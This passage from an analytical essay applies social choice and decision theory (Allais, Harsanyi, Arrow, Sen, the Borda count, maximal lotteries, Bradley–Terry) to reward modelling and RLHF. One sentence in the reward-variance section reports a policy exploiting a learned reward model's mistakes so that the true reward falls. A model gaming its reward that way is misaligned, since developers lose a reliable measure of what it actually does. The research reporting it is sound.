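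It is less clear how common this pattern is. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) examined 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the paradox fragile. It tends to appear when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle prize is close to the largest. Some experimental designs tend to reverse it.

In the common-ratio effect, people change their preference when both chances of winning shrink by the same factor. For instance, someone might prefer \$3,000 for certain to an 80 per cent chance of \$4,000, but prefer a 20 per cent chance of \$4,000 to a 25 per cent chance of \$3,000. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, found from 14,909 observations that this effect also depends systematically on how researchers design the experiment. If a developer elicits values through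 gambles, the values may therefore depend on which gambles the developer uses.

One defence of expected utility is to describe the outcomes more finely. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may involve regret, so it is arguably a different outcome from simply getting nothing. The two choices are then consistent. But if we can always redescribe outcomes this way, the axioms may no longer rule out any pattern of choices. Another defence is that people who violate independence are making a mistake, since they may make plans they later want to abandon.

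The philosopher Lara Buchak instead allows people to give extra weight to bad outcomes. In her theory, a gamble with probability $p$ of the better of two outcomes is worth

$$u(\text{worse})+r(p)\,[u(\text{better})-u(\text{worse})],$$

where the function $r$ describes the person's attitude to risk. If $r(p)=p^2$, and the utilities of nothing, \$1 million and \$5 million are 0, 1 and 2, the formula reproduces Allais's pattern. Buchak's axioms are weaker than the standard ones, but they still fix utility up to a zero and a unit.

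The utilities can be quite different, however. Person 1 was indifferent between B and a 5/6 chance of A. With $r(p)=p^2$, this makes B worth $(5/6)^2\times 6$, or about 4.2, instead of 5. So we can still have magnitudes without independence, but we have to settle how the person treats risk before we can calculate them.

Some sensible preferences about AI systems also violate the axioms. Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to treat two political parties alike. It may write a satirical poem about each party or refuse both requests, but it shouldn't write one and refuse the other. No sum of response values can represent this preference, because refusing the second request would have to be worth more than writing the poem if the chatbot refused the first request, and less if it didn't. Subramani and colleagues use a similar "XOR" ordering, adapted from earlier work, to show the limits of several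 ways of specifying objectives.

They also discuss someone who wants an outcome to have at least some threshold probability but doesn't care how far the probability exceeds it. If we give that outcome a higher value than the alternatives, raising its probability always counts as an improvement, even above the threshold. A designer with either of these preferences needs more than a value for each response or trajectory, and collecting more rankings won't change that.

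### Do gambles measure strength of value?

Harsanyi used expected utility to argue that the overall good is a sum. His aggregation theorem appeared in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* in 1955. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it for a fixed group of people and a finite set of outcomes. We have one ranking of lotteries for each person, by how good they are for that person, and one overall ranking. All of these rankings satisfy the axioms. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everybody, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for somebody, it is better overall. Harsanyi showed that the overall value of a lottery $L$ must then be

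$$W(L)=\sum_i w_i\,EU_i(L),\qquad w_i>0,$$

where $EU_i(L)$ is the lottery's expected utility for person $i$ and $w_i$ is a weight.

A two-person example shows why other formulas fail. Suppose option X gives the two people utilities of 4 and 0, option Y gives them 0 and 4, and option Z gives them 2 each. A coin toss between X and Y has an expected utility of 2 for each person, so both people are indifferent between the toss and Z, and the toss and Z must be equally good overall. A sum with equal weights makes the toss and Z each worth 4. If overall value were the product of the two utilities, Z would still be worth 4, but X and Y would each be worth 0, so the toss would be worth 0 too.

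Some people will see this as an objection to Harsanyi's conditions, because Z guarantees equality while the toss always leaves one person with everything. Greaves accepts that anyone who thinks equality is valuable in itself has a principled reason to reject the condition linking the overall ranking to individual ones.

Sen and the economist John Weymark made a different objection, that the overall good may not be a sum of well-being even if it is a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. The theorem ensures that utility puts outcomes in the same order as well-being, but the sizes of the gaps may differ. Suppose person 1's well-being from A, B and D is 36, 25 and 0, and person 1 is cautious about gambling with it. Person 1 might then rank gambles by the expected square root of well-being. The square roots are 6, 5 and 0, so person 1 would be indifferent between B and a gamble with a 5/6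 chance of A and a 1/6 chance of D. Person 1 would make the same choices if their well-being were 6, 5 and 0 and they were not cautious about gambling with it.

The difference matters when we add up values across people. When the chatbot gives B instead of A, person 1 loses a sixth of the distance from D to A in utility, but 11 points out of 36, or nearly a third, in well-being. A developer who used the utilities would underestimate the loss in well-being because person 1 dislikes risk.

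Harsanyi replied that Sen would still use these utilities to evaluate policies, so refusing to call them welfare only hid Sen's utilitarianism. Greaves thinks Harsanyi missed Sen's point, but defends him anyway. She argues that before decision theory, words like "well-being" didn't specify exactly how to measure the gaps between outcomes, so Harsanyi could choose a measure based on gambles without mismeasuring some independent quantity. On her view, the dispute is "a semantic storm in a teacup". In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) later conceded that he and Sen had ignored a feature of expected utility theory, though he still rejected the proposal where it was raised.

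Greaves's defence is strongest if we have no other way to judge the size of gaps in value. If someone can tell that one pain is much worse than another without imagining any gambles, that judgement is independent evidence, and risk-based utilities could contradict it. A developer who only wants to predict which policy one person would choose can ignore this dispute, but it matters if the developer uses the same utilities to measure how much each person stands to gain or lose.

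### The weights between people

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the chatbot example, equal weights favour B and weights of 10, 10 and 1 favour A, yet both sets meet all of Harsanyi's conditions. Greaves accepts this criticism, because we derive each person's utilities from a separate ranking and nothing connects their units. Requiring equal weights doesn't solve this, since we would first have to choose a unit for each person's values. The theorem also covers only one set of individual rankings at a time, so the weights could change whenever somebody's preferences do.

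Whitfill and Slocum get a common unit across prompts because a single developer ranks models that differ on many prompts at once. To get a common unit across people in the same way, somebody would have to rank options that help some people and hurt others. Harsanyi's theorem assumes we already have such an overall ranking. If we did, we could work out each person's weight from it, but a developer usually wants the weights to construct the ranking.

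Harsanyi tries to supply one with his other argument. He imagined an impartial observer who has an equal chance of being any member of the group and who ranks lotteries over whole positions, such as being person 1 with response A or person 3 with response B. The observer's choices would put everybody's values on one scale. But the observer has to judge what it is like to be each person, so Hausman's doubts about comparing people by imagining ourselves in their place apply here too. Two observers could also judge differently and arrive at different weights, even if both satisfy the axioms.

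We can learn from person 3's choices among gambles that replacing A with B is worth four and a half times as much to person 3 as replacing A with C. No number of such choices will show whether person 3 gains more from replacing A with B than persons 1 and 2 lose, because rescaling all of person 3's values would leave every choice the same.

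## What can an aggregation rule do with each kind of comparison?

Under the conditions that Arrow set out in 1951, a rule that uses the magnitudes within each person's values does no better than one that uses only rankings. Unless we allow some comparison between people, any rule that meets his other conditions must let one person's preferences override everyone else's.

### Majority cycles and Arrow's theorem

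In the three-person example, majority voting gives a clear answer, because persons 1 and 2 agree about everything and outvote person 3. But suppose three annotators rank responses X, Y and Z like this:

- Annotator 1: X, Y, Z
- Annotator 2: Y, Z, X
- Annotator 3: Z, X, Y

Response X beats Y by two votes to one, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, so majority voting produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Marquis de Condorcet published this paradox in 1785. A developer who holds a knockout contest can make any of the three responses win by leaving it out of the first round. If X meets Y first, for example, X advances and then loses to Z.

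Cycles become likely in large groups if every combination of rankings is equally probable, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer.

Arrow asked whether any other rule could do better. In his framework, a rule takes one ranking from each person, with ties allowed, and turns these rankings into a collective one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions:

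1. Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that people could have.
2. Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
3. Weak Pareto: if everybody prefers one option to another, it ranks higher collectively.
4. Non-dictatorship: nobody's preferences prevail in every case, whatever the others want.
5. Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the only preferences that affect the collective ranking of two options are people's preferences between those two.

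Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting meets all of them except social ordering.

One way to prove the theorem uses the same cycle. A group is decisive if one option ranks above another collectively whenever every member of the group prefers it. By weak Pareto, everyone together is decisive. We can split any decisive group with at least two members into two parts, G and H. Suppose that G ranks the options X, Y, Z, that H ranks them Y, Z, X, and that everyone else ranks them Z, X, Y. G and H both prefer Y to Z, so Y must rank above Z. If X ranks at least as high as Y, then X also ranks above Z, although only G prefers X to Z. If X ranks below Y, then H has prevailed, since only H prefers Y to X. Either way, a smaller group has prevailed against everyone else on one pair of options. By independence, it will prevail whenever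 people's preferences between those two options are the same as they are here, and a further argument extends its power to every other pair. We can keep splitting the decisive group until only one person is left, and that person is a dictator.

The rankings in this proof need not come from people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the theorem also applies when one person combines several criteria, and that philosophers have applied it to decisions made when unsure which moral theory is right. If a developer ranks responses by helpfulness, by safety and by honesty, a dictator is an objective that always overrides the other two. Some developers might want safety to have that role, but few would give it to a single annotator.

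We can avoid the theorem if we know that certain combinations of rankings won't occur. Suppose some responses differ only in length, and each annotator has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, majority voting then never produces a cycle and the median voter's favourite wins. The cycle above can't arise here because each of its three responses is somebody's last choice, and no annotator would rank the middle-length response last. But most responses also differ in accuracy, tone and much else, so developers can't usually rely on this.

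### Sen's framework

Sen generalized Arrow's framework by replacing each person's ranking with a function $u_i$ that assigns every option a number. The rule must give the same result for all numbers that represent the same facts, so each assumption about what we can measure and compare determines a set of transformations of these numbers that must not change the result.

| What we can compare | Transformations the rule must ignore | Acceptable rules |
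|---|---|---|
| Each person's ranking, with no comparison between people | A separate increasing transformation for each person | None (Arrow's impossibility) |
| Differences within each person's values, with no comparison between people | $a_i u_i + b_i$, with a separate $a_i>0$ and $b_i$ for each person | None (the impossibility remains) |
| Levels between people (who is better off) | One increasing transformation, the same for everybody | Leximin |
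| Differences between people (who gains more) | $a u_i + b_i$, with the same $a>0$ for everybody and a separate $b_i$ for each person | The sum |

Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains if we add information about magnitudes but no comparisons between people. Nebel explains why. Independence requires the collective ranking of A and B to depend only on how much each person values A and B. Person 3 values A at 0 and B at 9. If we may multiply person 3's values by any positive number and add any constant, we can turn them into 0 and 0.3, 50 and 51, or any other two numbers of which the second is larger. The rule has to treat all these pairs alike, so the only fact about person 3 it can use is that person 3 prefers B. The same goes for everyone else, so the rule can use only people's rankings.

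The magnitudes within person 3's values are still meaningful, since we can compare the gain from replacing A with B to the gain from replacing A with C. But a rule that used this comparison to rank A and B would be using C, which independence forbids. The Nash product's ranking doesn't change when each person's values are rescaled separately, yet the rule isn't a dictatorship, because it violates independence. When A and B are the only options, each is someone's worst, so both products are 0 and the two options tie. Adding C and D changes the baseline for persons 1 and 2, which is why B won when all four responses were available. Rescaling each person's values to run from 0 to 1 violates independence for a similar reason.

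### Leximin and the sum

If we can tell who is better off, we can use *leximin*, which ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is and settles ties by looking at the next worst-off. In the chatbot example, the worst-off person has 5 under B, 1 under C and 0 under A and D, so leximin picks B. It would still pick B if we squared every number in the table.

The rest of the leximin ranking is less appealing. C comes second, ahead of A, although replacing A with C lowers persons 1 and 2 from 6 to 1 and raises person 3 only from 0 to 2. Leximin would still rank C above A even if A were worth 6 million to each of the first two people. With level comparisons alone, we can't express that their losses are larger than person 3's gain.

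The economist Peter Hammond characterized leximin in *Equity, Arrow's Conditions, and Rawls' Difference Principle* (1976). His main condition covers cases where only two people care which of two options we choose, and they disagree. If one of them is worse off than the other under both options, the choice shouldn't go against that person. Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers, in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice* (1977), didn't assume any priority for the worse off. They required the rule to do four things:

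- to favour any change that benefits somebody and harms nobody
- to treat people interchangeably
- to disregard anyone whose values are the same under both options
- to ignore any increasing transformation that we apply to everybody's values at once

Only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, qualify. Leximax gives absolute priority to the best-off person affected. Kevin Roberts studied a wider class of rules in *Interpersonal Comparability and Social Choice Theory* (1980). If a rule treats people interchangeably and can use only level comparisons, it has to follow whoever occupies some fixed position, such as the worst-off or median person.

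The sum depends on each person's unit but, unlike leximin, not on where we put each person's zero. If we add 100 points to person 3's score for every response, B still has the higher sum, but leximin now picks A, because the worst-off person has 6 under A and 5 under B.

D'Aspremont and Gevers also proved that the sum is the only rule that uses difference comparisons but no level comparisons, treats people interchangeably and favours changes that benefit somebody and harm nobody. Suppose one option gives two people values of 1 and 5, and another gives them 3 and 3. Because the rule doesn't compare levels, we can shift each person's values separately. Subtracting 1 from the first person's values and 3 from the second's turns the options into 0 and 2, and 2 and 0. These are the same two numbers with the people swapped, so a rule that treats people interchangeably must count the options as equally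 good. Repeating such steps shows that any two options with the same total must tie, even if one distributes value much more equally.

Nebel objects that the swap assumes a 2 for the first person represents the same level of well-being as a 2 for the second, but we were supposed to be unable to compare levels. He replaces it with the condition that only the sizes of people's gains and losses matter, not who has them, which doesn't require us to compare levels. To get the sum from this condition, we only need to add that benefiting somebody and harming nobody is an improvement. Nebel therefore thinks that the condition is nearly equivalent to the conclusion, and that the argument for the sum is much weaker as a result.

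With only two options, adding up values is a weighted vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey that total utility is highest when each person's vote is proportional to their stake, meaning how much they stand to gain or lose. Between A and B, the stakes are 1, 1 and 9, so B wins by 9 to 2. Ordinary majority voting weights all three people equally, which would maximize the total if their stakes were equal.

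Nebel also argues that some rules other than dictatorships remain possible without comparisons between people. Suppose we pick a level of value for each person and rank options by how many people are above their own level. If each person's level is what they get from C, then B puts all three people above their levels and A puts only two. This rule uses only each person's own ranking of values, just as a collector who accepts only minerals above a certain Mohs hardness is still using an ordinal scale. The rule fails Sen's test because an increasing transformation can move somebody across their threshold, but Nebel counts that as a real change in well-being, so the ranking of options may change too.

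A developer could approximate such a rule by asking annotators whether each response is acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Arrow overlooked that people could give grades as well as rankings. The developer would still have to decide where to set each person's threshold for "acceptable", and a strict annotator would approve fewer responses than a lenient one who ranks them in the same order.

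### The Borda count

A developer who has only rankings and doesn't want a dictator can give up independence. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, consider this the general lesson of the work that followed Arrow. The best-known rule of this kind is the *Borda count*. Each person gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the most points wins. In the chatbot example, the result depends on which responses are available:

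| Available responses | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | – | – | A wins |
| A, B and C | 4 | 4 | 1 | – | A and B tie |
| A, B, C and D | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | B wins |

Each person's preference between A and B is the same in every row. C and D fall between B and A in person 3's ranking, but below both in the rankings of persons 1 and 2. Each added response therefore increases B's lead over A with person 3, while A's lead with each of the other two people stays at one point. In effect, the Borda count treats the number of options between two responses as a measure of how strongly someone prefers one to the other.

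With person 3's actual values of 0, 9, 2 and 1, the measure picks the same winner as the sum. But B would also win if those values were 0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, even though A would then have the higher sum. Adding a near-duplicate can also change the winner. Suppose we add a slightly clumsier version of A, which all three people rank just below A. A then gets 9 points and B gets 8, so A wins again. Conitzer and colleagues expect near-duplicates to be common among chatbot responses, and they warn that the Borda count, which some standard forms of RLHF use implicitly, handles them badly.

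People can exploit this too. If person 1 pretends to rank B last, below C and D, and the other two people answer honestly, A wins with 6 points and B gets 5. The political scientist Iain McLean defends independence on the grounds that such manipulation is widespread without it.

Arrow defended independence on the grounds that we can observe people's preferences among the options that are available, but not among options that aren't. The political theorist Gerry Mackie objects that independence excludes much more than this. In the US presidential election of 2000, it would rule out using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to decide whether they collectively preferred Al Gore to George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot and those opinions were as easy to observe as opinions of Gore and Bush. Mackie's point seems right for chatbots too. If annotators have compared B with C and D, the developer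 has that evidence and needs some justification for ignoring it. But it is weak evidence of how strongly people feel, because it depends so much on which responses the developer happened to include.

Giving up independence also leaves a developer with many rules to choose from. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters, relabelled here:

| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | X, Y, Z |
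| 4 | X, Z, Y |
| 9 | Y, Z, X |
| 4 | Z, X, Y |
| 2 | Z, Y, X |

Under the Borda count, Z wins with 25 points to Y's 24 and X's 20. In an instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, Z is eliminated first and X then beats Y by 12 to 11. The head-to-head majorities form a cycle, in which X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. The ranked pairs method ignores the narrowest victory, X's over Y, and so puts Y first. All three methods treat the voters equally, but each chooses a different winner.

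### Maximal lotteries

We can also respond to a cycle by choosing at random. Let $m(x,y)$ be the number of people who prefer $x$ to $y$ minus the number who prefer $y$ to $x$. A lottery $p$ is a *maximal lottery* if

$$\sum_{x,y} p(x)\,q(y)\,m(x,y)\ge 0$$

for every other lottery $q$. In other words, if we draw one option from $p$ and another from $q$ and ask everybody to vote between them, $p$'s option does at least as well on average, whatever $q$ is. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that at least one such lottery exists.

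In the cycle with three annotators, the maximal lottery gives each response a one-third chance. With the 23 voters, it gives X a chance of 3/11, Y a chance of 7/11 and Z a chance of 1/11. We can check this against a rival who always offers X. The lottery produces Y seven times in eleven, which loses to X by one vote, and Z once in eleven, which beats X by seven votes, so the margins cancel out on average. The same happens against a rival who always offers Y or Z.

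Arrow's theorem doesn't exclude this rule, because the rule gives a set of probabilities instead of a collective ranking. It also avoids some of the Borda count's problems. In the chatbot example, A beats every other response by two votes to one, so the maximal lottery always picks A, and adding C, D or a clumsier version of A makes no difference. But like majority voting, the rule doesn't use the sizes of gains and losses, so person 3's large loss has no effect on the result.

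Language models already choose their responses at random, so their developers may find such a rule more natural than election officials would. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the wider family of rules that produce probabilities may be fairer on controversial questions, where any single answer will leave out something important. Annotators might find it hard to compare probability distributions, but some of these rules require only comparisons between responses.

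### Arrow's theorem and RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF by treating annotators as voters and a model's outputs as the options. He concluded that there is no unique voting rule for training a model while treating every annotator equally. He recommended that developers publish the rule they use and build models for particular groups of users instead of aligning one model with everybody.

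The theorem supports a weaker conclusion. The Borda count treats annotators equally and always produces a ranking, so what rules it out is independence, and Mishra doesn't explain why a developer should insist on that condition. His recommendation to publish the rule holds up better, because different rules really do choose different outputs. In his example, 30 per cent of annotators rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, another 45 per cent rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25 per cent rank them 3, 1, 2. Output 2 has the most first places. In an instant runoff, output 3 drops out and output 1 wins with 55 per cent. (Mishra's text appears to give these two winners the wrong way round.)

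Mishra also uses another theorem of Sen's, about individual rights. Sen proved that if at least two people each get the final say on some private matter, no rule can respect both those rights and unanimous preferences for every combination of preferences. Mishra infers that a model trained by democratic methods can't respect every user's private preferences. However, his example doesn't contain this conflict. One annotator ranks three statements about a political party 3, 1, 2, and the other ranks them 2, 3, 1. He lets the second annotator decide between 1 and 3 and between 2 and 3, which gives the ranking 2, 3, 1 and respects the only preference they share, for 3 over 1. A system that gives each user a separate answer could also avoid the problem, provided users don't mind what it tells other people.

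Conitzer and colleagues focus more on which rule to choose, and they propose designs for both ordinal and cardinal data. In the ordinal design, a jury of annotators ranks the responses to each prompt, and a voting rule merges their rankings into one before the developer trains the reward model. In the cardinal design, the developer trains a model to predict how a person with given characteristics would rate a response, simulates the ratings of a representative sample of people, and combines them into a single reward.

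Averaging ratings can also encourage exaggeration. Suppose one annotator thinks a response deserves 3 out of 10 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, the annotator lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to 3. The median is 6 either way. Taking the median requires level comparisons, because one annotator's 6 must mean the same as another's, but the developer doesn't need to know how big the step from 5 to 6 is.

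The analogy between annotators and voters is weak in several places. One is that the number of possible responses is unlimited, but having more options doesn't avoid the theorem. Even if people could rank only three of the responses in any order, a rule that meets the other conditions must have a dictator over those three.

The lack of data causes more trouble. Different annotators usually see different pairs, so the developer doesn't have anyone's full ranking to compute a Borda count from. Any score based on how often a response wins will also depend on which other responses the developer happened to compare it with.

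Independence fits RLHF especially badly. A reward model also scores responses that nobody has compared, so its ranking of two new responses can depend entirely on how annotators judged other responses. Insisting on independence would mean rejecting this generalization, which is the main reason for having a reward model.

Dai and Fleisig suggest rewriting the conditions for this setting. They describe each text by a list of features and assume that each person has a weight for every feature, so a person's reward for a text is the weighted sum of its features. They also treat the annotators as a sample from a larger population. Some of the usual conditions no longer apply, such as the requirement that an option must win if a majority ranks it first.

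Dai and Fleisig's rewritten conditions can require more information than the originals. Under Condorcet's usual condition, an option that beats every other by majority vote should win, which in the chatbot example means A. Their version requires one text to score higher than another if people's rewards for it are higher on average by more than some margin. B's average advantage over A is 7/3, so B must score higher than A for any margin smaller than that. This comparison adds up differences in reward across people, which requires a common unit.

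## Do reward models learned from comparisons measure how much better a response is?

The Bradley–Terry model infers how much better one response is than another from how often annotators choose it. If response $y$ wins a share $p$ of its comparisons with $y'$, we can solve the model's formula for the gap in reward:

$$r(x,y)-r(x,y')=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A response that wins half the time has a gap of 0, one that wins 75 per cent of the time has a gap of 1.1, and one that wins 99 per cent of the time has a gap of 4.6.

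Comparisons provide evidence only about the gaps between rewards, since adding 100 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the predicted choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model "not an absolute measurement device" and advises developers to test it on comparisons that weren't used to train it. This is no objection to treating rewards as cardinal, which requires the gaps to be the right size but doesn't require a meaningful zero.

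### What choice frequencies measure

Treating the gaps as differences in value requires an explanation of why annotators sometimes pick the worse response. The usual explanation is that they perceive the value of each response with random error and choose whichever seems better. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley–Terry formula from such a model by assuming that the perceived difference follows a logistic distribution centred on the true difference.

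If the errors follow a normal distribution instead, the same choices imply different gaps. With logistic errors, winning 99 per cent of the time implies a gap 4.2 times as large as winning 75 per cent does. With normal errors, the gap is 3.4 times as large.

The size of an annotator's errors also sets the unit of the fitted scale. If the errors double in size, the fitted gaps halve, even though the annotator cares just as much as before. This is harmless if the errors are equally large for every pair, because the unit of a cardinal scale is arbitrary. But if an annotator judges spelling more reliably than medicine, pairs that differ in spelling are measured in a different unit from pairs that differ in medical content.

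Whitfill and Slocum give a counterexample. In one pair, the responses differ only in that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In another, one response gives accurate health information and the other dangerous medical advice. The better response wins nearly every time in both pairs, so the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally important. It can even score fixing the spelling as the larger improvement. If annotators know little medicine and spot the dangerous advice only 60 per cent of the time, the gap in reward is 0.4, against 4.6 for a spelling mistake that they spot 99 per cent of the time.

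The gap is also hard to measure when one response nearly always wins. Win rates of 99 and 99.9 per cent imply gaps of 4.6 and 6.9, but the better response has a 37 per cent chance of winning all of 100 comparisons at the lower rate and a 90 per cent chance at the higher one. If it wins them all, the formula gives an infinite gap, so the size of the fitted gap depends on how the developer discourages large rewards or when training stops.

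Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of any two responses, which can't show how often people prefer one to the other. A reward model can partly make up for this by learning from many similar pairs. *ResponseRank* (2025) tested this on synthetic data, where the true differences in utility are known, and found that standard Bradley–Terry models learn something about them, though it describes this information as indirect and possibly weak or noisy. A method that also used response times recovered the differences better.

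Whitfill and Slocum also asked annotators how much they would pay for each improvement. A model trained on these amounts predicted new ones with 56 per cent less squared error than a model trained on comparisons. This shows that a model can learn a pattern in the amounts, but the test favours the first model because it was trained on the quantity it was predicting.

Their other piece of evidence, that the amounts don't follow a logistic distribution, is weaker. They take this to contradict Bradley–Terry, but the model describes how choices vary around a given gap and doesn't require the gaps across a dataset to have any particular distribution.

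### Training uses the gaps

Training uses the gaps between rewards, whatever they measure. The ideal policy weights each response by its starting probability times $e^{\beta r}$. Suppose three responses start equally likely and $\beta$ is 1. With rewards of 0, 1 and 2, the relative weights are 1, 2.7 and 7.4, and the top response gets a probability of 67 per cent. With rewards of 0, 1 and 5, the ranking is the same, but the top response gets 98 per cent.

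A developer can offset a change of unit by changing $\beta$, because doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. But no $\beta$ makes rewards of 0, 1 and 2 behave like rewards of 0, 1 and 5, because the two gaps are equal in the first set, while in the second set the second gap is four times the first.

The gaps also affect how quickly a policy learns. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two properties of a reward model. Its accuracy is the share of pairs it ranks correctly. Its reward variance measures how far apart it scores the responses that the current policy is likely to give. If a policy gives two responses equally often, two reward models can rank them the same way but have very different variances. Rewards of 0 and 1 have a variance of 0.25, while rewards of 0.50 and 0.51 have a variance of 0.000025.

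When reward variance is low, the policy gets almost the same reward whatever it does, so training changes it slowly. Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount. Cutting the variance by a factor of a thousand makes this bound ten times as long. They also prove that, for a simplified kind of policy, training with a reward model that ranks every pair of responses correctly can be arbitrarily slow to improve the true reward, while training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly can be fast if it scores one good response far above everything else.

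In their main experiment, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as a stand-in for people's true values. They trained five reward models on its preferences and built a sixth by moving ArmoRM's scores closer together without changing their order. They then put all the models' rewards on the same scale.

The five ordinary models ranked only 59 to 66 per cent of the policy's own responses correctly, but had variances between 0.31 and 0.63. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had a variance of 0.11, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, improvement in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses.

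The larger gaps were not more accurate, since ArmoRM's own scores were correct by definition. Yet for the first couple of passes through the prompts, a learned reward model could improve the policy faster than those scores did. With longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell as the policy exploited their mistakes. The best gaps also depend on the policy, because the same reward model can give widely spaced scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's. A developer may therefore have good reasons unrelated to how much better one response is for stretching the gaps.

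Some uses of a reward model depend only on how it ranks responses, not on the size of its scores. Best-of-N sampling, for example, generates several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method.

### When annotators disagree

When a developer pools several annotators' choices, a 67 per cent win rate could mean that everyone slightly prefers the response, or that two thirds strongly prefer it and the rest strongly prefer the alternative.

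In the three-person example, persons 1 and 2 each value A one point above B, and person 3 values B nine points above A. If they choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, persons 1 and 2 each pick A 73 per cent of the time and person 3 almost always picks B. B then wins 51 per cent of the pooled comparisons, even though two of the three people prefer A. If person 3 preferred B by only 0.3 points, A would win 63 per cent. So the split in people's answers can distinguish two cases in which everyone's rankings are the same.

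But this depends on how error-prone people are. If all the values were ten times as large relative to the errors, everyone would nearly always pick their favourite, and A would win 67 per cent of the time however much person 3 cared. When people do make errors, the formula in effect measures each person's values in units of the size of that person's errors. Careless annotators therefore get less influence, which seems hard to justify.

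Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that no method can reliably recover the average of two annotators' rewards from pooled comparisons, even with unlimited data. Suppose one response beats another 75 per cent of the time. Both annotators might have a reward gap of 1.1 between the two responses. Or one annotator might be indifferent while the other almost always chooses the first response. The second annotator's gap could then be 10 or 1,000 with almost no effect on the pooled frequency.

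### Why the fit follows the Borda count

We can work out which ranking the Bradley–Terry model gives when annotators disagree. Suppose they compare every pair of responses to one prompt equally often, and the developer can give each response $y$ any reward $r(y)$. Let $p(y,z)$ be the share of annotators who choose $y$ over $z$. The model's prediction for this share is $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))$, where $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$.

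The developer minimizes the sum over all pairs of

$$-p(y,z)\ln\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-p(z,y)\ln\sigma(r(z)-r(y)).$$

If we raise $r(y)$ slightly, this term changes at the rate $\sigma(r(y)-r(z))-p(y,z)$, which is the predicted share minus the actual one. At the best fit, these rates must add up to zero over all of $y$'s opponents:

$$\sum_{z\ne y}\sigma(r(y)-r(z))=\sum_{z\ne y}p(y,z).$$

Each response's predicted wins therefore equal its actual wins. Now add $\sigma(0)=1/2$ to both sides, as if each response had also tied with itself. The left side becomes $f(r(y))$, where

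$$f(t)=\sum_z\sigma(t-r(z))$$

is the same function for every response. Since $f$ always increases with $t$, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has more wins. If annotators always choose the response they prefer, a response's wins are its Borda count divided by the number of annotators, so the fitted rewards rank the responses by Borda count.

Halpern and colleagues, who give a version of this proof, trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo. The proof assumes that the best fit has finite rewards. Here is that fit for the three-person example, with D's reward set to 0:

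| Response | Borda count | Fitted reward | Average value to the three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 7 | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| A | 6 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| C | 4 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The fitted rewards put the responses in the same order as their average values, but the gaps between them don't match. The largest gap in reward is between C and D, where the gap in average value is smallest. The model also predicts that B beats A 61 per cent of the time, but A wins 67 per cent of the time. The fitted rewards would be the same if person 3 kept the same ranking but barely cared which response won.

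How a developer prepares the data can also change the ranking. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent systems reduce each pair to a majority vote before fitting the reward. The fitted reward then ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win, which is the Copeland rule. In our example, this puts A first, and because no response loses to one ranked below it, the data set no upper limit on the gaps between rewards.

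### Near-duplicate responses

Like the Borda count, the fitted reward is sensitive to near-duplicates, so adding the clumsier version of A would give A a higher reward than B.

Procaccia and colleagues prove that the problem remains when the developer adds the usual penalty on large rewards. They also tested for it using descriptions of Paris. A language model wrote the descriptions and simulated three types of annotator, who attached different importance to food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave descriptions about romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-duplicate descriptions and trained again, descriptions about art had the highest average.

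They correct for this by giving less weight to responses that resemble others. They represent each response as a point in a space of possible responses and weight it by the share of the space closer to it than to any other response in the data. For example, three corners of a square get weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If we add a point close to the third corner, that corner's weight drops to 0.025 and the new point gets 0.395, while the other two weights change only slightly. In the Paris test, the weighting kept the average rewards roughly the same with and without the near-duplicates.

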